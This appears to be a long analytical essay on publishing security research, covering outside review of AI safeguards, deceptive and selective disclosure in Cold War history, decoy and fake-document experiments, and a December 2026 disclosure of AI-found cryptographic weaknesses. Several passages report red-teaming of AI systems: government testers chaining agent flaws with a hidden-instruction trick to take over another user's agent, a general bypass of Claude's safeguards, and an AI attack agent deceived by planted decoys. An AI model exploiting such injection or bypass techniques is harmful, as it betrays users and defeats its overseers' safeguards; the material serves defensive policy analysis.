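Anthropic and the agency had good reason to withhold the warning signs, since a list of what alarms nuclear weapons experts would interest a bomb designer. But they could have published more of the surrounding material. Outsiders could measure false alarms without any secret information if Anthropic returned the classifier's verdicts on a large set of harmless nuclear questions. Anthropic could also have paid outsiders to try to evade a similar classifier for a harmless subject such as beekeeping. If they easily got past that one, the nuclear classifier would probably have the same weakness.

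### Can scrutiny of one part vouch for the rest?

Critics of staged openness object that scrutiny of the published parts reveals nothing about the withheld ones. The Clipper record supports them, because the cipher that the five reviewers praised was sound and the flaw was in the access field. A publisher will also be tempted to show its best work.

Who chooses what outsiders examine matters more than how much they examine. Imagine a safeguard with 50 components, 10 of them flawed. If the developer selects 10 components for outsiders to examine, it can easily avoid every flawed one. If the outsiders pick 10 at random, they have a 92% chance of including at least one flawed component. Examining a fifth of the system can therefore give outsiders a good idea of the rest, provided the developer doesn't choose which fifth.

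Only vetted examiners can make that choice for secret material. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government researchers such access through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the access covered models, classifiers and training data. OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with the protections removed. Examiners can use an unprotected model to see what the safeguards block, which no outside user can do.

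The examiners found flaws that the companies had missed. The American team discovered two weaknesses in OpenAI's agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, but the researchers combined them with a known trick for feeding an agent hidden instructions and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. Government testers also found a general method for bypassing Claude's protections, which was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

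This is a much better answer to the objection than the Skipjack review was, because the examiners attacked working systems and the companies changed them. But the companies announced the results themselves, so the public can't tell what else the examiners found. Government examiners may also have their own interests. The NSA helped strengthen DES against a secret attack and, three decades later, promoted a random number generator that it could apparently predict. An intelligence agency might want some flaws in a widely used AI model to go unfixed. A company can guard against this by inviting examiners from more than one country, or from universities, and by letting them publish a verdict that it cannot edit.

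An outside review in November 2026 came closer to that standard. Anthropic's models had found a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two current encryption standards. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that several members of an independent group of 21 cryptographers received the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The group published its own assessment alongside the papers and found no practical threat at the key sizes in use.

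Anthropic released Lean proofs of 132 main statements. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, so readers didn't have to trust the group either. A person still has to judge whether the Lean statements mean the same as those in the papers, but that is far less work than checking the proofs by hand.

Lean can't do the same for a nuclear classifier, because nobody can define a dangerous question mathematically. The classifier's developers will have to rely on examiners and invite them back. The technique that came within one round of breaking Skipjack appeared about five years after the official review, and methods for attacking AI models change much faster than that. A 2025 certificate for a safeguard still in use in 2027 would be worth very little unless someone had tried to break the safeguard again in between.

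## Using publication to misdirect an adversary

Outsiders read a laboratory's papers to find its mistakes, but adversaries also read them to decide what to build and what to fear. Some strategists therefore want publishers to choose papers partly to influence those decisions. An adversary might then spend money on the wrong projects or decide against an attack.

A publisher can try to misdirect an adversary by drawing attention to true but less important work, by staying silent about important work, or by publishing falsehoods. The first two methods are selective disclosure, because everything published is true, and the third is deceptive disclosure.

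Suppose the drone laboratory wants to waste attackers' time. Its detector nearly always misses drones with slow, quiet propellers, and this is the weakness the laboratory most wants to hide.

| Practice | What the laboratory does | What attackers must believe | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | Publishes several true papers on its cameras, so that attackers work on camouflage | The laboratory writes most about what matters most | Its purchases and job advertisements, or a few test flights |
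| Silence | Publishes nothing about quiet propellers | There is nothing there to look for | A leak, another team's paper, or a gap where results used to appear |
| Falsehood | Reports that the detector catches quiet drones | The trial took place and the figure is right | Anyone who repeats the trial |

Emphasising one line of research can backfire. If the laboratory had publicised its microphones instead of its cameras, attackers would have built quieter drones and discovered the weakness by accident. The publisher therefore has to predict how the adversary will react. The emphasised papers are also true, so attackers can learn from them, and they may lead the publisher's own graduate students to spend years on the less important subject.

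Silence requires less of the adversary than a falsehood does, because it works as long as the adversary doesn't look for the result. It stops working if somebody finds the result independently or notices, as Flyorov did, that the papers have stopped. A falsehood can steer an adversary more precisely, but it also misleads the airport manager until someone disproves it, which a single test flight could do.

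### When states reveal what they can do

Governments faced this choice with weapons long before AI. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an enemy knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but an electronic method of disabling missiles may not, because the enemy can repair the weakness it exploits.

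A state that hides such a capability can't use it to deter anyone. If it only announces the capability, the enemy may not believe it. If it demonstrates the capability, the enemy may learn enough to develop a defence.

Green and Long advise governments to consider whether they have anything else that could do the same job as the capability, and how easily the adversary could counter it.

| | The adversary could counter it cheaply | The adversary would respond slowly or badly |
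|---|---|---|
| The state has no substitute | Conceal | Weigh the case |
| The state has a substitute | Weigh the case | Reveal |

Their example of an obvious case for concealment is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s, known from East German intelligence sources, for interfering with Soviet military command systems. The Soviet Union could probably have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily, and may have done so for its nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. At the other extreme, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio conversations in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which showed that Soviet officials were lying about the incident. The ability to listen in was useful but hardly unique, and changing the radio procedures would have been expensive for a slow-moving Soviet air defence force.

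Green and Long (2020) later applied the same conditions to actual state behavior in *Conceal or Reveal?* They argue that in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary could respond effectively. Submarine tracking shows why governments hesitate to reveal such capabilities. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviet Union developed countermeasures, and the United States took years to recover part of the ability.

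A state can also reveal part of the truth. Holmes (2020), reviewing the 2020 article in *Article Review 145*, suggests showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical data. In AI research, that would be an existence disclosure. Green and Long consider a bolder option, in which the state reveals the effect and deceives the adversary about how it works.

Under this theory, an army that has found one way into an enemy's air defence software should keep quiet, because the enemy can patch it. It could more safely reveal that it has a lot of computing power, since a rival can't build chip factories in a month. But a rival may copy an AI method instead of countering it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate this risk of technology spreading. The risk matters more for a published method than for a submarine, because a reader with enough computing power can start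 copying the method the same day.

Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, asks how the United States could use disclosures to make rivals waste money. Mahnken considers the speed and cost of a countermeasure, how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy would react, and how soon the state that revealed the capability could replace it with a better one. By the last test, a laboratory that replaces its AI model every few months loses little by describing an old one.

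Mahnken proposes publicising technological "dead ends" and expects that DARPA and the military laboratories have plenty of cancelled projects to choose from. Mahnken also proposes suggesting that a capability exists when it doesn't, and includes this under "selective disclosure", but deliberately creating that false impression would be deceptive disclosure.

### Silence about graphite

The usual example of misleading an enemy by silence is Fermi's 1940 measurement of neutron absorption in carbon, which Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe's group measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got a figure that was too high, probably because the samples were impure. A German physicist who had read Fermi's result would have had good reason to repeat Bothe's measurement. The German programme used heavy water instead of graphite, and nearly all of it came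 from one plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked.

Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognised that impurities could explain the result and told the army's weapons office. The historian Mark Walker has argued that officials preferred heavy water largely because sufficiently pure graphite looked too expensive. If so, they would have learned little of use from Fermi's number. Germany also spent far less on its programme than the United States did, and even with a working graphite reactor it would still have been far from building a bomb.

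The Americans withheld the number to deny Germany useful information, and could not have known that Bothe would get it wrong. Their silence left his mistake uncorrected but didn't cause it. If Bothe had used purer graphite, withholding the number would have gained them only the time his experiment took.

### True programmes that led nowhere

A more expensive precedent for emphasizing true work comes from the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States developed several very fast, high-flying aircraft, including the XB-70 bomber. The Soviet Union responded with the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, both very costly. Mahnken points out that most of the American aircraft never entered service, and that the Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stopping the low-flying bombers the United States used instead.

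Real projects that the Soviet Union could observe led it to spend heavily on the wrong threat. But the United States had started those projects because it wanted the aircraft, and it had to pay for them. It also suffered a similar scare in return, when Western analysts at first overrated the MiG-25 and their worries helped shape the F-15 fighter. A planned deception would also have to cost much less than the response it provoked. AI papers are cheap enough, but a paper is far weaker evidence of a military programme than a bomber that the adversary can see.

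### The missile-defence tests of 1983–84

The best-documented deceptive test programme is the Homing Overlay Experiment, in which the US Army tried four times between February 1983 and June 1984 to hit a missile warhead in space with an interceptor. The first three interceptors missed, and officials reported that the fourth destroyed its target.

In August 1993 *The New York Times* reported claims by unnamed former officials that the "Star Wars" programme had deceived the Soviet Union and Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* reports an allegation that scientists rigged the fourth test to secure hundreds of millions of dollars from Congress. The Independent reports a claim that both missiles carried radio beacons to guarantee that they met.

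Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office, to investigate. The summary of GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirms that the Defense Department had a deception plan to make near misses look like hits, to influence Soviet views of American missile defences. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the department dropped it before the third. The summary does not confirm that anyone faked the successful test.

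The auditors found that the interceptor did hit the target on the fourth test. It steered by its own infrared sensor, not by a beacon, and the collision destroyed the target without an explosive charge. Mahnken gives a slightly different account, in which the plan was still in place for the third test, but the interceptor again passed too far from the target for anyone to fake a hit.

GAO also found that the department never told Congress about the deception plan and did not report that it had made the fourth target easier for the infrared sensor to detect. The auditors considered this change reasonable, given doubts about the sensor, and concluded that the Army had not misrepresented the interceptor's performance. But a legislator who heard only that the interceptor had hit the target might well have thought the system was closer to working against a real attack than it was.

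Mahnken lists the reasons for abandoning the deception. After two misses, nobody could plausibly present the system as reliable. If the Soviet Union discovered the trick, it would also doubt real American achievements. The plan was hard to manage as the programme grew, and managers wanted its staff for other work.

Mahnken quotes the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that Soviet leaders treated President Reagan's announcement of missile defence as a real threat. But this can't be evidence that the rigged tests worked, because the interceptors never came close enough for anyone to use the trick. Respect for American technology and Reagan's speech seem to have been enough to convince Soviet leaders.

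### The Farewell affair

The Farewell affair involved planted goods and data more than published papers. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence called "Farewell", gave France about 4,000 documents on Soviet theft of Western technology. The documents, which France shared with the United States, included lists of what the KGB's collectors, known as Line X, still wanted.

Gus Weiss, an economist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed supplying altered versions of those items that would seem genuine on arrival and fail later. In *The Farewell Dossier*, he recalls putting the idea to the CIA's director in January 1982. He argued that it would succeed even if the KGB found out, since Soviet officials would then distrust everything Line X collected.

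| Claim | Source | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Vetrov supplied thousands of KGB documents | Weiss and other accounts | Well established |
| Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources | Weiss; many expulsions were public at the time | Well established in outline |
| American agencies passed altered products and misleading data to Line X | Weiss, who also cites a magazine report | Credible, but mostly from people involved |
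| Faulty chips, turbines and plans disrupted Soviet industry | Weiss, who names no sites | Unconfirmed |
| Sabotaged software caused a huge explosion in Siberia | A 2004 newspaper column | Contested |
| The Soviet Union never detected the operation | Weiss | Outsiders can't check it |

The explosion is the most famous part of the story and one of the least certain. The columnist William Safire, who had worked near Weiss in the Nixon administration, described it in a piece printed in Taipei Times (2004). Weiss's own account, published eight years earlier, mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion.

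Weiss also reports that the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar. Green and Long think this deception probably worked. By their account, the Soviet Union learned too little about stealth to defeat it, but did learn that it was real, which may have helped deter the Soviets. They cite a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet counter-stealth system.

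The missing system has a simpler explanation. According to Mahnken, a 1985 intelligence estimate had already predicted that Soviet air defences would stay vulnerable for at least a decade because of poor sensors, the enormous cost of replacing equipment and a slow development process. With those problems, the Soviet Union might have failed to counter stealth even if it had received accurate information.

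American agencies had unusual advantages in both deceptions. They had Line X's shopping list, so they knew what technology the Soviets wanted and which channels they would use to get it. They also had a spy inside a Soviet radar design bureau, Adolf Tolkachev, whose reports gave them insight into how Soviet engineers might respond. A university or company publishing an AI paper normally has no such intelligence. Mahnken doubts that the US government understands China or Russia today as well as it understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War. China's economy is also much stronger than the Soviet Union's was, so the United States would have to impose much larger costs for each dollar it spent.

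### Experiments with decoys

The nearest controlled evidence comes from computer networks. In the Tularosa study, 139 professional red teamers, people whom organisations pay to attack their own systems, each spent a day attacking a simulated company network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 123 of them.

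Every participant faced the same 50 real computers. Half the groups also faced 50 decoys that looked like real machines in a scan but could not be broken into. Some participants in groups with decoys, and some in groups without them, read a warning that there might be deception on the network. EternalBlue, in the last column, is a well-known attack on Windows computers.

| Condition | Participants | Successful attacks reported, average | Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines, average |
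|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys slowed the attackers. When they were present, 52% of commands containing a machine's address were aimed at a decoy, and every participant set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Decoys were more effective when participants were warned about them, contrary to the common view that deception has to stay hidden. Warned participants looked for the deception and touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't warned.

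A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some participants believed in deception that wasn't there. One complained that the network "was filled with deception" and described a day of false trails. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

The participants had one day, although more than half would normally have had at least a week, and they faced no risk of arrest. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also made many comparisons and left out most of the non-significant ones, so a few of the weaker results may be due to chance. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decoys run by language models, repeats an older view that simple decoys never fool an intelligent human attacker, and extends it to current AI-run decoys. Tularosa is better evidence that simple decoys can fool experts for a day, but it does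 not show whether they could do so for a month.

These results are even harder to apply to publication. An intruder has to work with whatever is on the network and loses time with every wrong guess, whereas a foreign ministry can ignore a paper, wait for someone to repeat the work, or ask a spy. The decoys were also most useful for detecting intruders, since honest users had no reason to touch them, but a published paper gives no warning when an adversary reads it.

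AI attackers can also fall for planted material. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) tested an AI attack agent called ARTEX against systems containing fake secrets. ARTEX extracted a planted fake in 55 of 110 valid runs and reported the fake as a genuine finding in 30. In five runs, it called one item a decoy but still reported another planted value as real. Its doubts came from consistency checks, such as finding that a leaked password failed to log in. An agency that uses AI to read foreign research might be misled in similar ways, but it could also use AI to check each paper for consistency with thousands of others.

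### Experiments with fake documents

Fake technical documents are closer to research papers. A defender surrounds one valuable file with many false versions, so that a thief can't tell which to trust. If a thief steals a real design and 99 equally convincing fakes, and needs a week to test each, finding the real one takes about a year on average. If a quick check eliminates nine-tenths of the fakes, the search takes about six weeks.

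The fakes must closely resemble the original. *Reversing the asymmetry in data exfiltration* (2018) recommends that a fake share about 70% of the real document's words, because thieves may first search for words they expect to find. An early generator, FORGE, replaced technical concepts with related ones from an expensive hand-built map of the subject. Its successor, WE-FORGE, chose replacements by statistical similarity between words, but it replaced only nouns.

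Hu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception*, used a language model:

1. The program scores phrases by how important they seem and discards the lowest 40%.
2. It leaves the title and first sentence alone, so the topic looks right.
3. It blanks out some of the remaining phrases, or whole sentences.
4. The model fills each gap to fit the surrounding text, with a penalty for restoring the original words.

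More than 40 volunteers reviewed about 1,400 fakes. Hu and colleagues report that their system beat the earlier methods at producing believable fakes that still protected the original information. But it is easier to write believable text than to invent a false design that engineers will waste months building. In one of their examples, "find an approximate solution" became "find a similar estimate", which would hardly delay a competent reader.

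Figures can also reveal that a paper is fake. *Contextual Chart Generation for Cyber Deception* (2024) warns that generated charts often look artificial. Readers also expect to run an AI paper's code, so a fake paper would need either code that reproduces its false result or an excuse for withholding the code.

No publicly known case shows that AI papers have misdirected a state. The historical cases involve weapons, reactors and stolen goods, and the experiments measure confusion over hours rather than bad investment over years. A successful deception might stay secret for decades, so the lack of a known case doesn't prove that nobody has managed it. But without one, anyone proposing such a policy for AI research is asking others to trust an untested method.

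### Who else is deceived

Unlike the altered turbines delivered to Line X, which deceived the people who had tried to steal them, a false paper deceives everyone who reads it, and nearly all of those readers are innocent.

A deception aimed at an adversary can also mislead others, most clearly the government's own legislators. GAO found no evidence that the Defense Department had deceived Congress about the fourth missile test, but Congress had spent a decade funding missile defence without knowing about the deception plan. The Independent reported that the test strengthened Reagan's position against growing scepticism in Congress and among allies. A government could reduce this problem by briefing a few cleared legislators, but their colleagues would still vote based on the published story.

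Military planners may be misled too. Green and Long describe how secrecy keeps many officials from learning the facts. In some classified war games, players must trust that a secret capability will work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust". If the capability is a bluff and only a handful of people know, commanders could make plans that depend on it.

Investors may fund a company because of its published results, and a company that knowingly misleads them risks prosecution for fraud. Allied researchers may try to build on a false result. If the drone laboratory falsely claimed to detect quiet propellers, an allied airport might buy the system, and a student elsewhere might spend a year failing to repeat the trial.

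Once readers learn that a publisher has lied, they also trust its genuine papers less. Suppose an urgent repair costs a water utility $50,000 in lost service, while ignoring a true warning would cost it $60,000 on average. The utility should make the repair only if it thinks the warning is at least 83% likely to be true. If a scandal lowers its confidence from 95% to 80%, it will skip the repair. Weiss saw general distrust as a bonus when the KGB was the victim, but distrust among water utilities would help attackers.

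A successful bluff can also be dangerous. After the F-117, a real stealth aircraft, entered service, the Soviet Union raised its air defence budget by 8% a year, according to Mahnken. A rival that believed in an imaginary AI weapon might also spend more, or rush its own system into use with less testing. If it built a real weapon in response, the bluffing state would need a defence against it, which would probably cost more than the deception.

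A misleading paper may not fool an adversary with other sources. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer at Hughes had sold the Soviet Union information about the B-2 stealth bomber's radar, despite security measures that added perhaps 10–15% to the aircraft's cost. An AI laboratory usually spends much less on security than the B-2 programme did. If a spy shows that a paper is false, the adversary also learns what the publisher wanted it to believe, and can guess why.

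Publishing false results also conflicts with the main reason for publishing, which is to get scrutiny from capable outsiders. Outsiders who tested a false result would discover the lie and announce it. A publisher could protect the lie by withholding the code and data, but it would then lose that scrutiny.

### Does selective disclosure avoid the problem?

Defenders of misdirection reply that it doesn't require lying. They say that every laboratory chooses what to publish, that nobody has a right to read all of its work, and that an adversary who draws the wrong conclusion from true papers is responsible for its own mistake. The laws of war even allow ruses such as decoys and false information against an enemy.

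The reply answers some of the objections well. A true paper on the drone detector's cameras doesn't lead students to waste time on a result that can't be repeated. Outsiders can check it, and its authors don't have to retract it if the policy becomes public. The laboratory can stay silent about quiet propellers without inventing anything. The rule on ruses gives the reply less support, because it concerns enemies in an armed conflict and most people who read a journal in peacetime are not enemies.

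A true statement can still deceive. An airport manager told only "94%", for example, would be misled on a wet night. The omission in the fourth missile test was deceptive in the same way. If a publisher chooses a true statement because readers will draw a false conclusion from it, the policy has become deceptive disclosure.

The philosopher Sissela Bok's 1978 book *Lying* suggests asking whether the person responsible for a practice could defend it openly to reasonable people, including those it affects. Drivers can accept a policy of using unmarked police cars without knowing which cars are unmarked. Similarly, a laboratory could announce that its internal network contains decoy files, and the Tularosa results suggest that the announcement might make the decoys more effective. It could also announce that it never publishes the blind spots of equipment in use, so that readers would know that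 a lack of reported weaknesses isn't evidence that there are none.

A policy of occasionally publishing false papers in journals fails the test, because readers who knew about it could no longer rely on any paper from that source. Selective emphasis passes only in a mild form. The drone laboratory can publish more about cameras than propellers and say openly that security affected the choice, but attackers will read this too, so some of the misdirection will be lost. The laboratory can still hide the particular weakness, as long as its headline figure shows that there is one.

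## The December 2026 disclosure of cryptographic weaknesses found by AI

In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies announced that some of the cryptography that protects the internet was weaker than people had thought. They did not say which part was weaker or how they knew, and readers started trying to work out these details the same day.

### The cryptography involved

Secure connections usually begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line. RSA, the older of the two main kinds, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the other kind, a computer starts at a public point on a curve, makes a secret number of jumps according to a fixed rule, and publishes the point where it lands. Its security relies on the extreme difficulty of working out the number of jumps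 from the two points. On a 256-bit curve, the best publicly known method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

A large enough quantum computer would break both kinds, so NIST has issued post-quantum standards. The main ones are based on lattices. Replacing the old cryptography takes years. An executive order of June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

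### From private reports to public warnings

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. They withheld the exact dates. According to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), anonymous sources told the New York Times that Anthropic knew of the weakness by October at the latest and that OpenAI reproduced it in November.

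Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to the Reuters report, which appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention a pause in their joint statement.

On 30 November Anthropic published its lattice papers, which described the theoretical quantum attack that 21 outside cryptographers had reviewed. The papers concerned the new post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the secret findings.

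On 2 December, the NSA, the White House cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, warned that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate advisory, the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies endorsed the move the same day. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a mathematical cryptographer who called such a warning "quite rare".

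Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, was the first outside body to confirm the discovery. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that it was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, as Constantin reports. Two days later OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

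On 6 December Reuters reported three proposals that the NSA had shared with AI companies. People in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the agency meant these as formal rules or who would enforce them.

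| Item | What officials and companies did | What came out unofficially by 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the findings | Published on 2 December | Vague rumours had circulated beforehand |
| Affected algorithms | Withheld, except that the companies ruled out NIST's post-quantum standards on 5 December | A weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography |
| Methods | Withheld | Rumours only |
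| Discovery dates | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld | Anthropic by October, OpenAI in November |
| Severity | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Conflicting estimates |
| Advice to defenders | Published on 2 December | Engineers' interpretations of it |
| Access to the findings | Restricted | Several companies and at least one foreign agency received briefings |
| Customers' use of AI for similar research | Companies announced new limits on 5 and 8 December | The NSA wanted limits too |

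The joint statement gave no date or condition for releasing the methods. One possible condition is that a set share of internet traffic has moved to post-quantum cryptography, which outsiders could measure.

### Whether defenders got enough to act on

Disclosing only that a weakness exists can do more harm than silence when defenders have no replacement to install. In this case, NIST had already published replacement algorithms, and defenders could switch to them without knowing how the attacks on the old ones worked.

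The NSA advisory also gave practical instructions. The main ones included making an inventory of public-key algorithms, modernising the systems that issue digital certificates, and deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can patch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). For systems that can't move yet, the agency named temporary alternatives, including RSA with 3,072-bit keys and the larger elliptic curve P-384.

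Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, used this to set priorities for engineers. Secure connections come first because adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later. A widely available method protects these connections by combining the old key exchange with a post-quantum one. Digital signatures are harder to fix because a system that accepts both old and new signatures is still open to forgery with the old kind, so it gains little protection until the last old key is gone.

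A specialist therefore had enough information to start work. But Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software, found the advisory hard to interpret without knowing the NSA's earlier recommendations. An engineer at a small water utility would probably have had to wait for a supplier to act.

The main information defenders lacked was the attack's cost. If it costs $100 million, a hospital should probably fix its ordinary software flaws first, but if it costs $1,000, cryptography should come first. The agencies' phrase "immediate and widespread" didn't make the cost clear. Valsorda thought it could mean that the attack already worked but few organisations could afford it.

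Some defenders were told more. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing. Geo News reports that Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their own moves after the announcement. Briefing defenders was a sensible use of controlled access, because one change by Cloudflare or a browser maker protects millions of people.

### How quickly hints narrowed the secret

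Valsorda inferred the likely target on the day of the advisory, using only public text:

1. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which are both larger than 256 bits. This pointed to P-256 and other widely used 256-bit curves.
2. It still allowed RSA as a temporary measure, so RSA seemed less affected.
3. It attributed the new threat to AI companies' discoveries and mentioned no advance in quantum computers, so the attack probably ran on ordinary machines.

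Valsorda's conclusion was a good guess, but the NSA's list alone could not prove it. The algorithms on the list already lacked approval for national security systems, so the agency might have been repeating its old policy. Matishak and Martin also noted that the guidance did not describe the algorithms as broken.

By the next day Prince had given a broader hint, advising people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his posts. A company following his advice would have seen little point in switching from a 256-bit curve to RSA, which the NSA had listed as a temporary alternative. Then the security writer Bruce Schneier added to an earlier post that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. To a cryptographer, "broken" may mean only that an attack takes less work than expected.

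On 5 December, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) described a rumour that breaking an N-bit curve would take about 2^(N/3) steps instead of 2^(N/2). For a 256-bit curve, that would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵, a factor of roughly 7 trillion. By Cook's rough estimates, the energy for an attack would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion. If the rumour is true, P-384 would have 128 bits of security, the level people had expected from a 256-bit curve. Nobody had confirmed the rumour by 8 December.

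On 7 December, The New York Times reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. Tangermann reports that it affected only a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography, and that an attacker apparently would not need a quantum computer. This is consistent with Valsorda's reading, but the newspaper's sources were anonymous and did not make clear how severe the weakness was.

The name of the algorithm therefore stayed out of the mainstream press for only five days, and specialists had a good candidate within hours. Knowing the name probably helped capable attackers less than it might seem, because anyone using AI to look for weaknesses in public-key cryptography would have tried elliptic curves early, given how much depends on them. The announcement that somebody had found a weakness was more useful to them, since it showed that more searching was likely to succeed. Official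 secrecy protected the method better than the name, since the rumours described how much work the attack would save but not how to carry it out.

Attackers can use advice about which algorithms are safer to infer which are weaker. The NSA could have made this harder by telling everyone to abandon RSA and all elliptic curves immediately, but then owners of old equipment would have had no temporary alternative.

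### Guesswork and panic

NIST sets civilian cryptography standards, but its first statement came late on 3 December and named no affected algorithm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that this left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful official source. Their distrust is understandable after its role in the Dual_EC_DRBG standard. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, so outsiders relied on hints that might or might not have been based on inside information.

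The hints also conflicted on urgency. Prince called the matter "a big deal", while Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories and described the move as a strategic priority, not an emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cited other experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

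Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that Bitcoin, which uses 256-bit elliptic curves to authorise payments, fell to a two-year low. Within hours of the warning, four wallets inactive for nearly 17 years each moved 50 bitcoins to newer addresses. The timing suggests that their owners were worried, though nobody has shown why they moved the money. A security researcher told people with less than $10 million in assets to stay put and watch for scams.

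Soghoian's larger worry is that organisations will rush a change that needs careful testing. If a hospital replaces its cryptography over a weekend and loses access to patient records, the warning will have caused harm without any attacker. The worry is reasonable, but on 8 December it was too early to count such failures. The pressure also had benefits. Besides the changes at Google and Mozilla, OpenAI and Anthropic moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027.

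### Why people confused two sets of findings

Within three days, Anthropic published papers on a possible future weakness in post-quantum cryptography and the NSA announced a secret weakness in cryptography already in use. Both warnings involved AI, Anthropic and the post-quantum standards, so people could easily connect them.

| | Anthropic's lattice papers | The secret findings |
|---|---|---|
| What they concern | Mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards | Older cryptography now in use, reportedly elliptic curves |
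| Is the method public? | Yes | No |
| Would an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes, an astronomically powerful one | Reportedly not |
| What defenders should do | Keep using the standards | Move to those standards sooner |

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the lattice papers did not improve attacks using ordinary computers or weaken systems based on unstructured lattices, which lack the regular patterns that the new quantum attack uses. Anthropic nevertheless said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which the new standards use.

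Some news coverage connected the two stories. Otto wrote on 2 December that the NSA's push followed the lattice disclosures. Matishak and Martin noted the same day that it was unclear whether the official warning referred to Anthropic's papers, because the NSA had referred to several companies and had not changed its advice on the lattice standards.

NIST then added to the confusion by saying it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. Soghoian points out that this appears to refer only to the lattice papers, but readers could easily have taken it as a comment on the secret findings.

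This confusion could have led people to postpone moving to the new standards if they believed that the secret attack broke them. The agencies could have prevented much of the confusion with one sentence on 2 December saying that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. OpenAI and Anthropic published that sentence three days later, so they evidently did not consider it too sensitive to disclose. No source shows that anyone intended the confusion.

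### Whether anyone else has found it

No independent discovery outside the AI laboratories had become public by 8 December. This is weak evidence that none exists, because no more than a week had passed since the announcement and an intelligence agency that found the same attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

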